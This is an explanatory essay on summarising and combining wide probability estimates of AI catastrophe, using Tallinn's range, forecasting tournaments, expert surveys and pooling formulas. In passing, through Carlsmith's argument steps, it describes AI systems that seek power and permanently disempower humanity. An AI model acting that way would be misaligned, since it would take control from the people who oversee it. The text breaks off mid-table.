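# Combining and compounding wide probability ranges for AI catastrophe

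## Estimates of AI catastrophe and how far apart they are

Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that it will kill most people, or everyone, or leave humanity with no say over its own future. This probability is informally called p(doom). There are no past cases to count, so every estimate is a judgement, and the estimates run from practically zero to practically certain. Some people give a range instead of a single figure. Anyone who wants to use these estimates, for example to decide how much testing a new model needs before release, has to summarise them somehow. If the risk recurs each time a company trains a bigger model, they also have to calculate the combined risk. Several methods exist for each task, and they can produce very different results from the same inputs.

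In April 2023, Jaan Tallinn reduced a wide risk range to a single figure and considered how the risk would compound. Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, invested early in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic, and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz asked him how likely a serious catastrophe was within two, five or ten years. Tallinn instead gave a 1% to 50% risk of a "life ending disaster" for each tenfold increase in the computing power, or compute, used in a training run. Such increases were then arriving every 6 to 18 months. He took the geometric mean of 1% and 50% to get a single figure of 7%. He added that we could probably do five or six more of these increases,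 and that by then we would be more likely dead than not.

That conclusion depends on how the range is summarised and how the risk is compounded over several steps. The ordinary average of 1% and 50% is 25.5%, more than three times Tallinn's 7%. Whether five or six steps bring the total risk above one half depends on both choices. Tallinn acknowledged that 7% was a simplification. Labenz asked him whether the world had just survived a 7% chance of extinction when OpenAI trained GPT-4, released a month earlier. Tallinn wanted to say no but attributed that to hindsight. He fell back on the range, saying that 7% was only a point estimate but that a figure below 1% would have been unreasonable. Earlier in the same conversation, he had called it a "fairly confident prediction" that everyone dies if the world cannot rein in these experiments. Most of the increase from 7% to that level of confidence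 has to come from repeating the experiments.

### Odds, means and hazards

A few terms make it possible to say precisely how far apart two estimates are.

The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. *Log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds. In base ten, odds of 1 to 100 have log-odds of −2, even odds have log-odds of 0, and odds of 100 to 1 have log-odds of +2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so they spread out probabilities that bunch up near 0% and 100%.

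The *arithmetic mean* of two numbers is their ordinary average, which for 2% and 8% is 5%. The *geometric mean* is the square root of their product, which for the same numbers is 4%. The geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, and it falls further below it as the inputs move apart, which is why Tallinn's geometric mean is 7% when the arithmetic mean is 25.5%. Taking the geometric mean of odds is also possible, and is the same as averaging log-odds. For example, odds of 1 to 100 and 1 to 1 have base-10 log-odds of −2 and 0, which average to −1, or odds of 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. Tallinn took the geometric mean of probabilities rather than odds.

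An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so 0.1% and 10% are two orders of magnitude apart. A *hazard* is the probability that catastrophe happens at one step, given that it has not happened before. Tallinn's 1% to 50% is a range for a hazard. If the hazard is 10% at each of two steps, the chance of avoiding catastrophe at both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the cumulative risk is 19%. The total is less than 20% because the second hazard applies only if catastrophe did not happen at the first step.

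### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tallinn's range spans a factor of fifty, but the gaps between different people's estimates are far larger. The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve forecasting, ran from June to October 2022. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, its research director, explains that the institute ran the tournament because earlier estimates were scattered and their definitions of AI risk ranged from people finding AI annoying to human extinction. His team spent about six months on definitions before asking participants any questions.

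The 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. They went through four stages, in which they gave individual forecasts with written reasons and then refined both in teams. According to the summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the organisers offered prizes for persuasive reasons. They could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for the distant questions they used a substitute: each forecaster also predicted what the other participants would answer, and earned a better score for predicting well. "Extinction" meant a human population below 5,000. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median answers for AI were these:

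| AI causes… | Group | by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| catastrophe | superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| extinction | superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In relative terms, the experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the near future. The experts' median estimate for extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', compared with about eight times for extinction by 2100.

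The medians don't show most of the disagreement, though. Half the superforecasters put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 0.38%, and the estimates in that half varied widely. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, a gap of eleven orders of magnitude. The AI experts were closer together. Most of their estimates were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, with two outliers far below. For extinction by 2030, however, the experts' estimates also differed by roughly ten orders of magnitude.

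The factor of 100 billion is a poor measure of the typical disagreement because it depends on just two people. It is also unclear whether someone who types "one in a trillion" believes anything different from someone who types "one in a million". Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very improbable events, and a survey by the organisers supports this. They asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median was 5% among people who answered in percentages, and about six orders of magnitude lower among people who answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. In a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), one employee wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that superforecasters and experts were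 less prone to it. That is plausible, but an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be large.

Differences in wording are less likely to explain the gap between the groups, since both answered the same questions in the same format. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's view. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less so if participants were looking for support for what they already thought, on questions where no one would soon prove them wrong.

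The institute then tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. The worried half put the risk at 25% and the sceptical half at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject, and Karger thought they understood one another's arguments well by the end, but they barely converged. The organisers also looked for events before 2030 that might resolve the disagreement. The best one they found would, on average, narrow the 25-point gap by about one percentage point.

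Forecasters' track records so far do not identify a group whose estimates could simply replace everyone else's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Both groups had given low probabilities to the AI progress that occurred. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts 24.6%. The experts did better on AI, but over all the resolved questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy also had no detectable relation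 to how high they put the long-run risks.

### The reviewers of Carlsmith's report

Such gaps can arise even when everyone follows the same argument. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith split the question into six steps, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied. The first four steps are that such systems become feasible (65%), that people have strong incentives to deploy them (80%), that building safe ones is much harder than building attractive but unsafe ones (40%), and that some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%). These figures, as listed by Hadshar, multiply to about 14%. The last two steps, that the damage grows until humanity is permanently disempowered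 and that this counts as an existential catastrophe, bring the total down to roughly 5%. A year later Carlsmith raised this estimate to more than 10%.

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to fill in their own probabilities. Christian Tarsney, a philosopher, gave 55%, 80%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 80%. None of these is extreme, and their product is 3.5%. Another philosopher's overall estimate was 0.00002%, or one in five million. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be fatal, gave more than 77%. The highest estimate is nearly four million times the lowest.

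Multiplication accounts for some of this gap. If two people's estimates differ by a factor of twelve at each of six steps, their final estimates will differ by a factor of about three million, even though no single disagreement looks absurd. Soares also objected that cutting an event into many stages and multiplying can make it seem less likely than it is, and that one could as well list all the things that must go right for humanity to survive. The low figure is less unusual than it looks, since at least a tenth of the tournament's superforecasters gave an even lower probability of extinction by 2100.

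### Public statements in September 2026

These disputes reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a post in which he put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate".

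Other estimates are far from 10%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from the same week, gives the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%. It also quotes Yann LeCun, who, like Hinton, is a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". LeCun's remark implies an upper limit, but its value depends on how likely one thinks a nuclear holocaust is. The tournament's superforecasters put nuclear extinction by 2100 at 0.074% and nuclear catastrophe at 4%.

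Yampolskiy's figure shows why the choice of scale matters. His 99.99% is only ten times Hinton's 10% as a probability, but about 90,000 times as large when both are expressed as odds (9,999 to 1 compared with 1 to 9). Yampolskiy gives a good outcome a one in ten thousand chance. That is as extreme as putting the risk of doom at 0.01%, but only odds and log-odds reflect this.

Hinton has also said that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outside it sounds like an airline announcing that one flight in ten will crash. The estimates also don't all refer to the same event. Hubinger was talking about the death of every human within ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,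 had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include much less severe outcomes.

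## Making the estimates answer the same question

Hubinger's 10% and Amodei's 25% can't be averaged as they stand, because they refer to different events and only Hubinger's has a deadline. Before combining estimates, it is worth checking each one's event, deadline and condition, and whether it is one person's range or a summary of many people's single figures. Tallinn's 1% to 50% is one person's range for a "life ending disaster". Its deadline is the next tenfold increase in training compute rather than a date, and it assumes that someone goes ahead with that increase.

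### Event, deadline and condition

Definitions of catastrophe vary widely. In a study described by the University of Queensland (2026), experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The 2022 tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of 10% of humanity, which is about 800 times the study's threshold for deaths.

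No formula converts the probability of one event into the probability of another, though logic sometimes sets a limit, since extinction can't be more likely than a broader category that includes it. Otherwise, the best guide is how the same people answered both questions. The tournament's AI experts had a median for catastrophe by 2100 that was four times their median for extinction, and for superforecasters the ratio was between five and six. Dividing a catastrophe estimate by five is therefore a defensible way to get a rough extinction estimate. Loss of control is harder to convert because people could lose control of AI and survive, or die from a virus that an AI under human control helped someone make.

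Respondents don't always follow the wording closely either. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, with 2,778 respondents, randomly assigned three versions of its extinction question. One asked about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no date. Another covered only cases where humans cannot control the AI, and the third covered only the next 100 years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader, the median was 10% for the loss-of-control version and 5% for the other two. But the loss-of-control version describes only some of the cases in the general version, so it can't be more probable. A factor-of-two difference between surveys with different wordings is therefore weak evidence that their respondents disagree.

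Deadlines and conditions can matter far more. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from the wave of 19 May to 10 June 2026. The event was a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panelists answered for a world of slow progress, where AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and for one of rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were these:

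| AI progress to 2030 | by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The largest estimate is 125 times the smallest, though the event and the group of experts are the same. In the slow world, moving the deadline from 2030 to 2100 multiplies the estimate by 25, and switching to the rapid world then multiplies it by five. Two journalists could report that experts put the risk at 0.08% and at 10%, and both would be quoting the same survey correctly.

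The unconditional probability is the sum of the conditional probabilities, each multiplied by the probability of its condition. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, and someone gave them probabilities of 70% and 30%, the risk by 2100 using the panel's medians would be 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10%, or 4.4%. Doing this calculation separately for each panelist is better, because the panelist who gave the median estimate on one question may not have given the median estimate on another.

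The weights need the same scrutiny as the risks. Panelists in an earlier wave estimated what share of the panel would choose each progress scenario, which is a prediction about other people's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* initially presented these predictions as ordinary probabilities, and the institute revised it after readers objected.

Some estimates depend on what people do about the risk. The experts in the Queensland study rated 18 of the 24 risks as more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic if nobody acts to reduce them over the next five years. Assuming pragmatic mitigation, they rated five that high. A forecast that assumes inaction can be a good argument for acting, but it will be too high if people act.

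### One person's range or many people's figures

A wide range of numbers can mean that one person is unsure or that many people disagree. When 1,321 researchers answered the general version of the 2023 question, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, but possibly no single researcher was that unsure. Tallinn's range describes only his own uncertainty, not how many others share it.

Disagreement between people and uncertainty within each person's estimate both matter. Collecting only best guesses leaves out how unsure each person is of their own figure. Treating the ends of Tallinn's range as two experts, one at 1% and one at 50%, misrepresents his uncertainty as a disagreement between two people who are each sure of a figure he considered extreme.

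### Moving an estimate to another deadline

Two forecasts with different deadlines can be compared by converting each into a yearly hazard. Suppose the hazard *h* is the same every year. The probability of getting through *n* years is then (1 − *h*)ⁿ, which must equal 1 − *P*, where *P* is the probability of catastrophe by the deadline. Solving for the hazard gives

*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*).

For small probabilities this is close to *P* divided by *n*. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a web page that charts AI forecasts, applies the formula to forecasts from the 2022 tournament over 75 years. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 becomes about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the AI experts' 3% becomes about 1 in 2,500. The page compares these with the tolerated risk of failure for one existing dam, which it gives as 1 in 10,000 a year.

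The formula also shows how much a misquoted deadline can change an estimate. Hubinger said "within the next decade", but *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) reported a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". At a constant hazard, a 10% chance over ten years is about 4.4% by the end of 2030, so the misquotation more than doubles the risk for that period.

A constant hazard is a strong assumption, and the panel's answers allow a check on it. Counting from mid-2026 and taking each deadline as the end of the year, the medians imply these yearly hazards:

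| AI progress to 2030 | 2026–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| rapid | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

With rapid progress, the hazard is nearly constant until 2050 and then halves, while with slow progress it rises and then falls. Extending the 2026–2030 hazard to 2100 would give 15% for rapid progress, compared with the median expert's 10%, and 1.3% for slow progress, compared with the median expert's 2%. Errors of that size are tolerable when the estimates themselves differ by factors of a hundred.

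The constant-hazard assumption fits the 2022 superforecasters much worse. They gave extinction a probability of 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100. A constant hazard would turn the first figure into about 0.001% by 2100, roughly 400 times lower than their actual forecast. They evidently expected nearly all the danger to come after 2030. When a forecaster has given estimates for several dates, it is safer to use those estimates and apply the formula only between those dates.

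An estimate without a deadline can't be converted to a yearly figure. Of the survey's three versions of the question, only the one about the next 100 years can be converted. Its median of 5% is about 1 in 2,000 a year.

### Zeros, round numbers and repeated evidence

Some respondents answer 0%. A few may mean that the event is impossible, but on a form that invites whole percentages, a zero may only mean "less than half a percent". The difference hardly affects a median or an arithmetic mean, as AI Impacts points out, but a single zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero. Deleting the zeros is a poor remedy because it removes the most sceptical people and pushes the result up. It is best to ask those people again on a finer scale. If that is not possible, an analyst can replace each zero with a small number, such as 0.1%, repeat the calculation with a much smaller one, such as 0.0001%,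 and report both results. If they differ greatly, the result depends heavily on the number chosen to replace the zeros.

Rounding distorts small probabilities the most. Someone who answers 5% may mean 4% or 7%, which changes little, but someone who answers 1% may mean one in a thousand or one in a million.

Repeated evidence is harder to see in the data. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the survey's general question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the models learned from overlapping text, including published polls of experts, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are not independent judgments. If someone pooled them with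 answers from 30 people who averaged 3%, weighting every answer equally, the mean would rise from 3% to 9.4%, largely because the models had repeated what other people wrote.

Averaging more estimates helps less when their errors are correlated. Under a standard formula, if *n* equally accurate estimates have errors with a correlation of *r* between each pair, their average is as accurate as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, 241 estimates are worth about two. Nobody knows the right correlation for forecasts of extinction, but the formula suggests giving weight to separate lines of evidence and counting estimates that share the same evidence as little more than one estimate.

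People copy each other too. In the 2023 experiment with 22 forecasters who disagreed about AI, the Forecasting Research Institute found that one of the most informative questions for both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following peers may be sensible, since they may know something relevant, but it means that ten colleagues with similar numbers provide less evidence than ten strangers with similar numbers would.

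### Percentages and "1 in X"

The form of the question can matter more than anything discussed so far. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 members of the public alongside the 2022 tournament. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, says they were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

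In a follow-up, the institute first showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) through death by lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The institute then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower, respectively, than the corresponding percentage answers.

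The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which of them changed people's answers. A list that includes lightning deaths and newborns becoming president may lower answers, just as a percentage box raises them towards whole numbers. The follow-up also doesn't show which answers are closer to what people believe.

AI Impacts doubts that the effect undermines its own survey of researchers. Someone whose real estimate was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see how they would reach 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who hadn't, whereas an artefact of the format should shrink with reflection. These are good reasons to think the researchers' 5% doesn't reflect a real estimate of one in a million. They don't rule out a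 smaller distortion, and nobody has reported the same test on experts.

AI Impacts also notes that this result has been seen only once. But other surveys of the public have been similarly unstable. *Public opinion about existential risk* describes several online studies that Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017, in which the median probability of human extinction within 50 years ranged from 0.00001% to 1%. The means stayed between 11% and 18%, because in each study a minority of roughly that size put the probability at 50% or more. Before pooling answers to both formats, an analyst should at least check how far the two sets differ.

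### Disagreement that remains

Careful definitions remove some of the apparent disagreement about AI risk, and the 2023 experiment suggests how much remains. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy and by others in the effective altruism movement. Everyone estimated the probability of the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions that might change their minds. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on this, and the concerned experts 31.

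The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%, so the ratio between them fell from 250 to about 167. Many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments. The institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap can't be used to estimate how far apart two typical experts are. But the result shows that people can still disagree almost as much after weeks of discussion using a shared definition.

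The two groups' estimates were much closer for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. Their medians were 30% and 40%. Both groups also thought AI would very likely exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100 (90% and 88%). But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, although the broader definition must also explain some of the convergence.

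Any conversion that assumes a constant yearly hazard would also erase the two groups' disagreement about when the risk is concentrated. Spread evenly over a thousand years, the concerned group's 40% would put the risk by 2100 at about 4%, yet the group gave 20% for a narrower event by that date.

### The objection to giving numbers at all

Some critics think no adjustment can make these estimates useful. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was not unreasonable, but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The economist and writer Harford (2026) agrees in *The problem with P(doom)*. Forecasters normally improve by setting a deadline and waiting to see who was right, but nobody would be alive to check a forecast of human extinction that came true. Harford also doubts that a correct number would be enough. A mainframe manufacturer once forecast world demand for computing power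 without asking whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops, so even a perfect forecast would have misled the company.

Shendruk, a data journalist, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Unlike air crashes, AI catastrophe has no record of past cases to base a probability on, and Shendruk argues that combining baseless numbers only produces another baseless number.

That last point is partly right. Averaging can cancel errors that differ from person to person, but it can't remove an error that everyone shares or create evidence that nobody had. The individual numbers may still contain information. AI Impacts concedes that researchers' forecasts are unreliable, but argues that the forecasts disproved a common belief that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction.

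The stronger reply is that decisions depend on probabilities whether or not anyone states them. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says that AI policy debates already assume the risk is big enough to matter, and that writing down the figures lets people see where they differ. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and reliably prevent a disaster by 2030 that officials value as a $100 trillion loss. Rejecting the rule because of its cost makes sense only if the probability of the disaster is below 0.01%, so an official who does so without naming a number is still acting as if the probability were that low.

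This doesn't make anyone's 10% well founded, but a decision may not need much precision. The panel's medians for 2030, 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress, would both justify the $10 billion rule. If the rule cost $500 billion, the threshold would be 0.5%, and the decision would depend on whether officials expected slow or rapid progress.

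## Averaging probabilities or taking the geometric mean of odds

Suppose an official needs a single probability for an AI catastrophe and trusts two forecasters equally. Given the same deadline and assumptions, one estimates 1% and the other 50%. These are also the ends of Tallinn's range, but here each is one person's best guess.

The simplest method is the linear pool, or ordinary average. For *n* estimates *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ it gives

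*p* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*,

which is 25.5% for the official. It is also the usual choice, according to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011).

The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. Each probability *p*ᵢ becomes odds *o*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ), and then

*o* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*) and *p* = *o* / (1 + *o*).

The official's estimates are odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 1. The square root of their product, 1/99, is about 0.1005, which converts back to a probability of 9.1%.

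Either formula can give some forecasters more weight than others. If the official trusts the 1% forecaster twice as much as the other, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The weighted average of the probabilities is then 17.3%, and the weighted average of the log-odds corresponds to a probability of 4.5%.

The choice of formula hardly matters when estimates are close. Averaging 20% and 40% gives 30%, and taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 29%. For the 2022 tournament's medians for extinction by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, the results are 1.7% and 1.1%. But for the final medians of the sceptical and concerned groups in the 2023 experiment, 0.12% and 20%, averaging gives 10.1% and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%.

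### The geometric mean of raw probabilities

Tallinn's 7% (7.1% before rounding) comes from a third formula, the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves. This formula gives inconsistent results depending on whether the official pools the chances of catastrophe or the chances of avoiding it. The same two forecasters put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 99% and 50%, and the geometric mean of those is 70.4%. The pooled chances of catastrophe and no catastrophe add up to only 77.4%, although one of the two must happen. An official who started from the chance of avoiding catastrophe would put the risk at 29.6%, about four times Tallinn's figure and higher than the ordinary average.

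When forecasters disagree, the geometric means of their probabilities for an event and for its opposite add up to less than 100%, because the arithmetic means add up to 100% and the geometric means are lower. Dividing each geometric mean by their total fixes this and gives the same probability as taking the geometric mean of odds. For estimates of 1% and 50%, the geometric mean for the event is 7.1% and the total is 77.4%, so the corrected probability is 9.1%. Skipping the correction makes little difference when every estimate is small. For 0.1% and 5%, the result is 0.71% instead of 0.72%.

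### When each formula is exact

A formula is exact if it gives the same answer as someone who knew how the forecasters' numbers related to the truth and to each other. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) derives the conditions under which various formulas are exact and checks those conditions by simulation.

Averaging is exact when one source is right, nobody knows which, and each is equally likely to be. Their example is a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of a yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and both readings are equally likely, the overall probability is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%. This is the law of total probability, used earlier to combine the slow and rapid scenarios. It would apply to the official's case if the risk depended on an unknown fact, such as whether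 current safety methods will keep working on much more capable systems, and one forecaster's figure were correct if they do and the other's if they don't. If both outcomes are equally likely, the risk is 25.5%.

The condition is strict because the wrong forecaster's number must add nothing to what the right one knows, and it must be impossible to tell from the numbers who is right.

Often, though, forecasters have different evidence about the same situation, and then the right answer can lie outside the range of their estimates. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Two experts each watch one flip today and forecast tomorrow's. If they watched the same flip and it landed heads, each should say two-thirds, and so should anyone who hears from both. If they watched different flips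 and both landed heads, each will still say two-thirds, but the right answer is three-quarters, while any average of their forecasts is two-thirds.

For independent evidence, the exact method is to multiply odds. Suppose both forecasters start from the same prior, meaning the probability before they saw their evidence, and its odds are *o*₀. By Bayes' rule, each forecaster multiplies these odds by a factor that measures the strength of their evidence. Someone with both pieces of evidence would apply both factors, but *o*₁ × *o*₂ includes the prior twice, so the combined odds are

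*o* = *o*₁ × *o*₂ / *o*₀.

From an even prior, two forecasts of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) multiply to odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. Multiplying odds requires evidence that is independent given the outcome. Even Neyman's two separate flips don't meet this condition, because both carry information about the same coin's bias. Multiplying their odds would give 80% instead of the correct 75%.

For the official's two estimates, the result depends entirely on the prior:

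| Shared prior | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

If the prior is 50%, the second forecaster has learned nothing, and the pooled probability equals the first forecaster's estimate. If the prior is 1%, the first forecaster has learned nothing, and the pooled probability equals the second's estimate. If the prior is 0.1%, both have found evidence of danger, and the pooled probability should be higher than either estimate. Forecasters have no agreed prior for AI catastrophe and rely on many of the same arguments, so this formula is rarely usable here. But the table shows that two estimates alone don't determine a pooled probability.

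The geometric mean of odds is harder to justify exactly. Neyman shows that, with a shared prior, it is the answer a hypothetical expert would give if their evidence were as strong as the average of everyone's evidence. That answer is correct if everyone has the same evidence, but then honest and competent forecasters would all give the same number, and any average would give that number too.

Tammet and colleagues consider two forecasters with independent evidence and an even prior who both exaggerate by doubling their log-odds. The first forecaster's evidence justifies odds of 4 to 1, but they report 16 to 1. The second's justifies 1 to 2, but they report 1 to 4. Multiplying the justified odds gives 2 to 1, or 67%. The geometric mean of the reported odds is the square root of 16 × 1/4, which is also 2 to 1 because the square root undoes the doubling. Averaging the reported probabilities,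 94% and 20%, gives 57%.

This match depends on the number of forecasters. With ten, the formula takes a tenth root, so it is exact only if each forecaster overstates their log-odds tenfold. For a large panel, it is better to think of the geometric mean of odds as a compromise for people whose evidence partly overlaps.

Tammet and colleagues also measured the cost of using the wrong formula. In their simulations, a bettor at even odds divides the stakes according to the pooled probability. Losing one bit means ending up with half as much money as a bettor who knew the exact probability. The average losses, in bits per bet, were:

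| Exact formula | Averaging | Geometric mean of odds | Multiplying odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |
| Multiplying odds | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |

A bettor who loses 0.089 bits per bet relative to another has 54% of the other's money after ten bets. The geometric mean looks like a safe choice in the simulation, where it loses almost nothing even when averaging is exact, but not for the official. If the average of 25.5% is right, using the geometric mean's 9.1% loses about 0.16 bits. That is about 80 times the geometric mean's loss in the simulation, because the two formulas differ much more on 1% and 50% than on typical simulated forecasts.

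With two forecasters and an even prior, all three formulas always give probabilities on the same side of 50%, so a test that only counts correct yes-or-no predictions can't distinguish them. Decisions about catastrophes usually depend on much smaller probabilities, where the formulas can give different answers.

### Regrouping outcomes

Another approach is to ask what properties a good formula should have. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews the early work on this. One difference between the two formulas is whether the result depends on how finely the question divides the outcomes.

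With more than two outcomes, geometric pooling takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| | Extinction | Permanent loss of control, with survivors | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1% | 49% | 50% |
| Second forecaster | 49% | 1% | 50% |
| Average | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Geometric pool | 10.9% | 10.9% | 78.1% |

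If the official had asked only whether either catastrophe would happen, both forecasters would have said 50%, and both formulas would have given 50%. Asking for more detail lowers the geometric pool's estimate of the risk to 21.9%, while the average stays at 50%.

McConway and Wagner each published a proof in the early 1980s that favours averaging. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) explains that they considered formulas whose results always obey the laws of probability. Of these, only the linear pool, which averages the probabilities, applies the same rule to each event separately and keeps any probability on which everyone agrees.

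Whether this is an advantage depends on why the forecasters disagree. In one of Neyman's examples, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and assigns it a probability of 0.04% and each of the others 49.98%. A second expert does the same with the second bed, so the monster is almost certainly under the third. The geometric pool gives the third bed 94.6%, but the average leaves it at 49.98%. Similarly, if the first forecaster in the table has good evidence against extinction and the second has good evidence against loss of control, the official should be more optimistic than either of them.

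Experts' answers to other questions can also show whom to trust. In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), a man asks two professors whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, and how likely Nixon is to be an extraterrestrial. A professor who took that possibility seriously would be a poor guide to Nixon's address too. But if the man averages their answers with weights he chose beforehand, their views on extraterrestrials don't affect the probability he gets for New Jersey.

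### Updating before or after pooling

Geometric pooling does better when new evidence arrives. Suppose researchers make a discovery, and both of the official's forecasters agree that it is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. Each multiplies their odds by four, so 1% becomes 3.9% and 50% becomes 80%. The official could pool these new estimates, or take the old pooled figure and multiply its odds by four:

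| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 57.8% | 41.9% |
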